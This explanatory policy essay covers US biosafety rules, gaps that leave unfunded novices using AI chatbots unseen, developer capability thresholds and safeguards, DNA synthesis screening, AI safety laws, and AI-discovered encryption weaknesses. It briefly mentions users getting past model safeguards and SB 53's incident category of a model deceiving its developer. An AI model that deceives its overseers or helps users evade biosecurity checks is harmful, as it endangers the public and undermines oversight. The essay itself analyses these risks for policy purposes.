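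The policy is in force but not fully implemented. The deadline for universities to set up their committees has not passed, and the 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued guidance and the review bodies exist. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one passage of the policy requires a committee only where research might be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with federal life-science funding.

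The suspension has stopped work that few people would call dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, counts 40 projects still on hold in September, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told Huxiu that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research.

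Dropping the list also makes the system depend more on expertise. Anyone can check whether a germ is on a list, but it takes knowledge of the field to judge whether an experiment has a "non-trivial likelihood" of producing a dangerous result, which is the policy's test. Officials made this change just as models began to help people who lack that knowledge.

Research without federal funding faces little oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous germs and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. The 2026 policy does not change that programme.

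### Work done only on a computer

The policy exempts purely computational work, so a biologist with a federal grant can generally design a new germ in software, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the germ. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to convene a group to monitor AI in biology instead of restricting it.

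Computational work is exempt for good reason. A design on a screen can't infect anyone, and banning such work would stop a great deal of research on vaccines and drugs. The exemption works well when the same laboratory designs and makes something, because the making brings in the review committee. But when a model supplies the plan and a stranger carries it out, both steps are exempt, the plan because it is computational and the laboratory work because it is private.

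### A novice the system cannot see

Suppose a bookkeeper with no training in biology decides to work with a dangerous microbe at home and asks a chatbot how to do it.

She pays for everything from her savings, so she never submits a proposal or signs a statement about its risks. She has no institution, so no committee reads her plan. The policy "strongly encourages" organisations without federal money to adopt similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later, but she does not want that funding.

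The duty to stop and report when research becomes dangerous would not help either, because the bookkeeper might not recognise the danger and would have nobody to tell.

At a university she would also have had to ask people for help. A supervisor might have wondered why she wanted to know, and a technician might have mentioned the conversation to someone. Such curiosity is a form of oversight, though no policy requires it, and it is absent when she asks a chat service without involving a colleague. The only organisations that could see her questions are the deployer and the developer.

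Criminal law still applies to a novice who attempts dangerous research. Federal law bans biological weapons, and possessing a listed germ without authorisation can be a crime in itself. But police have to learn of the work before they can act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

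### How much the gap matters

The rules did not cover the bookkeeper even before chat services existed. Leaving her out was safe because she could not have made any progress on dangerous research, so the gap matters only to the extent that AI models have changed that.

The evidence that AI gives novices an expert's abilities is mixed. Novices with mid-2025 models did much better than those without them on computer-based tasks, but no better at completing a chain of laboratory tasks. Specialists still doubt that anyone learns bench work from text. A novice would also need materials and equipment.

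An attempt at dangerous research succeeds only if every step does, so the chances of completing each step multiply. Suppose that without a model, 2% of people who make an attempt get a workable plan, 10% of those obtain the materials, and 5% of those complete the laboratory work. The chance of success is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. If a model raises the share who get a workable plan to 20%, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. If sellers then become careful enough to cut the share who obtain the materials to 1%, the chance falls back to 1 in 10,000, though the model is as helpful as before.

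The figures are invented, and real hurdles are not so separate. A model that helps with the plan may also help someone fix a failed experiment. More people may try once success looks possible, and when the potential harm is this large, even a small chance deserves attention. Still, the arithmetic supports controlling whichever step remains hard.

The gap is probably more dangerous when the person is a former graduate student with some bench experience and no current employer. The former student falls outside the policy just as the bookkeeper does, but has fewer obstacles left to overcome.

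*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides prevention into four areas: general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools, and DNA orders together with laboratory regulation. Laboratories, the main concern of policy since 2012, share the fourth area with DNA orders.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

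Leading developers now assess whether their models could help novices do dangerous work, a question federal research policy leaves out. A developer defines a level of ability it would consider dangerous, then tests for it before releasing a model. The tests include written questions, planning tasks, attempts by outside experts to extract harmful help, and sometimes trials with people. If the model reaches that level, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer must add safeguards before release. These typically include filters that block certain answers, account monitoring, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

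OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its "high" threshold for biology at meaningful help that enables novices to create *known* biological or chemical threats. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the bookkeeper would not qualify even as a novice. The framework compares AI's help with the tools available in 2021, before chat services became popular. This keeps the baseline from rising each year as search engines absorb AI, which is a problem for the trials.

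Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for weapons capability. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology, also as a precaution. Both companies acted without proof that a novice could build a weapon with their model's help, which is sensible when getting proof would mean waiting for a novice to do it.

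This system covers people a university committee would never encounter. Its weakness is that one company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and earns revenue from releasing the model. University committee members also review their colleagues' work, but the federal policy bars members with conflicts of interest and places an independent board above the committee.

### Companies as licensing bodies

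A filter that stops the bookkeeper will also stop some virologists, since they ask many of the same questions. Developers have responded by giving verified professionals fuller access. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme that gives selected life-science institutions a less restricted version. In February 2026 it began a scheme that lets computer security specialists get more help after verifying their identity. In April Anthropic went further and limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

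A developer that runs such a scheme decides who is qualified, what they may do and when to withdraw permission. A state medical board makes the same decisions under a statute. When West Virginia's board refused Dent a certificate, the law had already set out three ways to qualify, and he could appeal to the Supreme Court. A biologist whom a developer turns down can usually only ask the developer to reconsider, or try a competitor.

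The company also needs a way to recognise experts, and the easiest evidence to check is who employs them. Verified access therefore tends to favour the same universities and large firms that research policy already covers. An independent researcher, or a small laboratory in a country whose institutions the company doesn't know, may be just as competent but unable to prove it.

Developers could easily improve some of this by publishing their criteria, giving written reasons for refusals, and paying for an outside panel to hear appeals, as some industries do for consumer complaints. They could also accept each other's verifications. But with a shared list of approved people, one company's mistake could shut someone out of every service, so outside appeals would be even more necessary.

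### The companies that sell DNA

The bookkeeper may still need to buy DNA, whoever advised her. Many companies make it to order, and they can compare each order with sequences from dangerous germs and check who is buying.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies began working on safeguards after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and that voluntary screening software followed within a few years. In April 2024, a White House framework made screening a condition of federal funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but the 2025 executive order required the framework to be revised or replaced too.

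Under the policy of 5 November 2026, people with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes what a supplier has to do:

- screen all but the shortest orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- check who the customer is
- report suspicious orders to the authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

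The policy also covers machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench. Such a machine must not run a job that a verified tool has not authorised, except during limited offline use. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The screening requirement has the same gap as the research rules. The bookkeeper has no federal funding, so she may buy from any supplier. A supplier that sells only to private customers has no duty to screen. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone, but careful firms already complain that careless ones undercut them.

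That is one reason the industry supports a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June whose signatories included leaders of DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. They warned that the knowledge barriers that have kept people from biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". The request is a good one, even though it is easy for AI companies to ask another industry to take precautions, because screening works the same way whether the advice came from a chat service, a textbook or a downloaded model.

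AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* lists a House bill from 31 August 2026 that is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules that cover them.

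### What the law requires of developers

Laws in California, New York and the EU now turn developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, covers the most powerful models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar, and the state's lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act sets binding duties, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they meet them.

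| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Broadly the same | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Write and follow a safety framework; assess and reduce severe risks; give documents to regulators |
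| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

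SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" in making a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The EU code also treats it as a severe risk when a model lowers the barriers to such weapons for malicious people.

A large developer that breaks its own published framework violates SB 53, but the law doesn't set how strict the framework's commitments must be. The developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. None of the three regimes requires a government licence before release.

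SB 53's incident rules would not have covered the bookkeeper's conversations. They apply to harm that has already resulted from a catastrophic risk, certain injuries after theft of a model or loss of control over it, and a model that deceives its developer in dangerous ways. A user getting past the safeguards and obtaining a plan does not yet count as an incident, but a university scientist has to report an experiment that may have become dangerous, even if no one is ill.

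The American penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 fully covers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million.

### Cryptography in December 2026

Even with a perfect plan, a novice in biology still has to carry out the work, and suppliers can screen orders for materials. That check isn't available in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, because the plan is nearly the whole job.

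Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes AI-assisted attacks on weakened or little-used ciphers. The attacks affected no system in everyday use. Later, researchers at Anthropic and at OpenAI, working independently on models not yet on sale, discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

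The companies had told the government months earlier. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had made faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them complied. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was also considering tighter restrictions.

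The joint statement announced no pause. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping users develop new attacks. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that they also moved up the schedule for replacing their own encryption by several years.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, argued the day before against slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing a weakness while engineers prepare a repair, but distinguishes disclosing a weakness from discovering it. She argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it for decades and failed, and that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country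 or a few companies. A pause would leave a weakness in place for a less scrupulous researcher to find. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

Her distinction is sound for the companies' own researchers, who can find a flaw and keep quiet about it. It is harder to maintain once a model is on sale. If the model can find such weaknesses, every user has the means to find them, and withholding one result achieves little. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and read them years later, while the companies themselves need until the first half of 2027 to replace their systems. So the case for letting research continue is stronger than the case for releasing the ability to everyone before the repairs are done.

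For oversight, how the government intervened matters as much as the result. It went straight to the developers, with no grant to withhold and no published rule to enforce. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He thinks the encryption response was sensible, and it may well have been. But outsiders cannot check what standard the agency applied, and a company that disagreed would have had no public way to challenge it.

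### Models that nobody can gate

Controls that depend on a developer monitoring its users don't work with open models. Laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks still apply to a large company that releases an open model, but a developer in a country without such laws may never have tested its model.

Strict safeguards on commercial services can also push people towards open models. A legitimate biologist may switch because she is tired of refusals, and the bookkeeper may switch to avoid being watched. In both cases the commercial developer no longer sees the conversations that might have alerted it.

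Despite this objection, the safeguards still delay when a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone, and that delay is valuable if somebody uses the time. A developer can also leave the most dangerous material out of a model's training data, which is harder for someone who downloads the model to undo than its refusals. But some of the same material trains models to help with vaccines, so leaving it out also makes the models less useful to honest researchers.

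If the law makes every DNA seller check orders, a seller can still refuse a novice's order, whatever she has learned from an open model. The equivalent in cryptography is to replace vulnerable encryption before a downloadable model can find the weakness. Thousands of organisations that have never trained a model would have to do that work.
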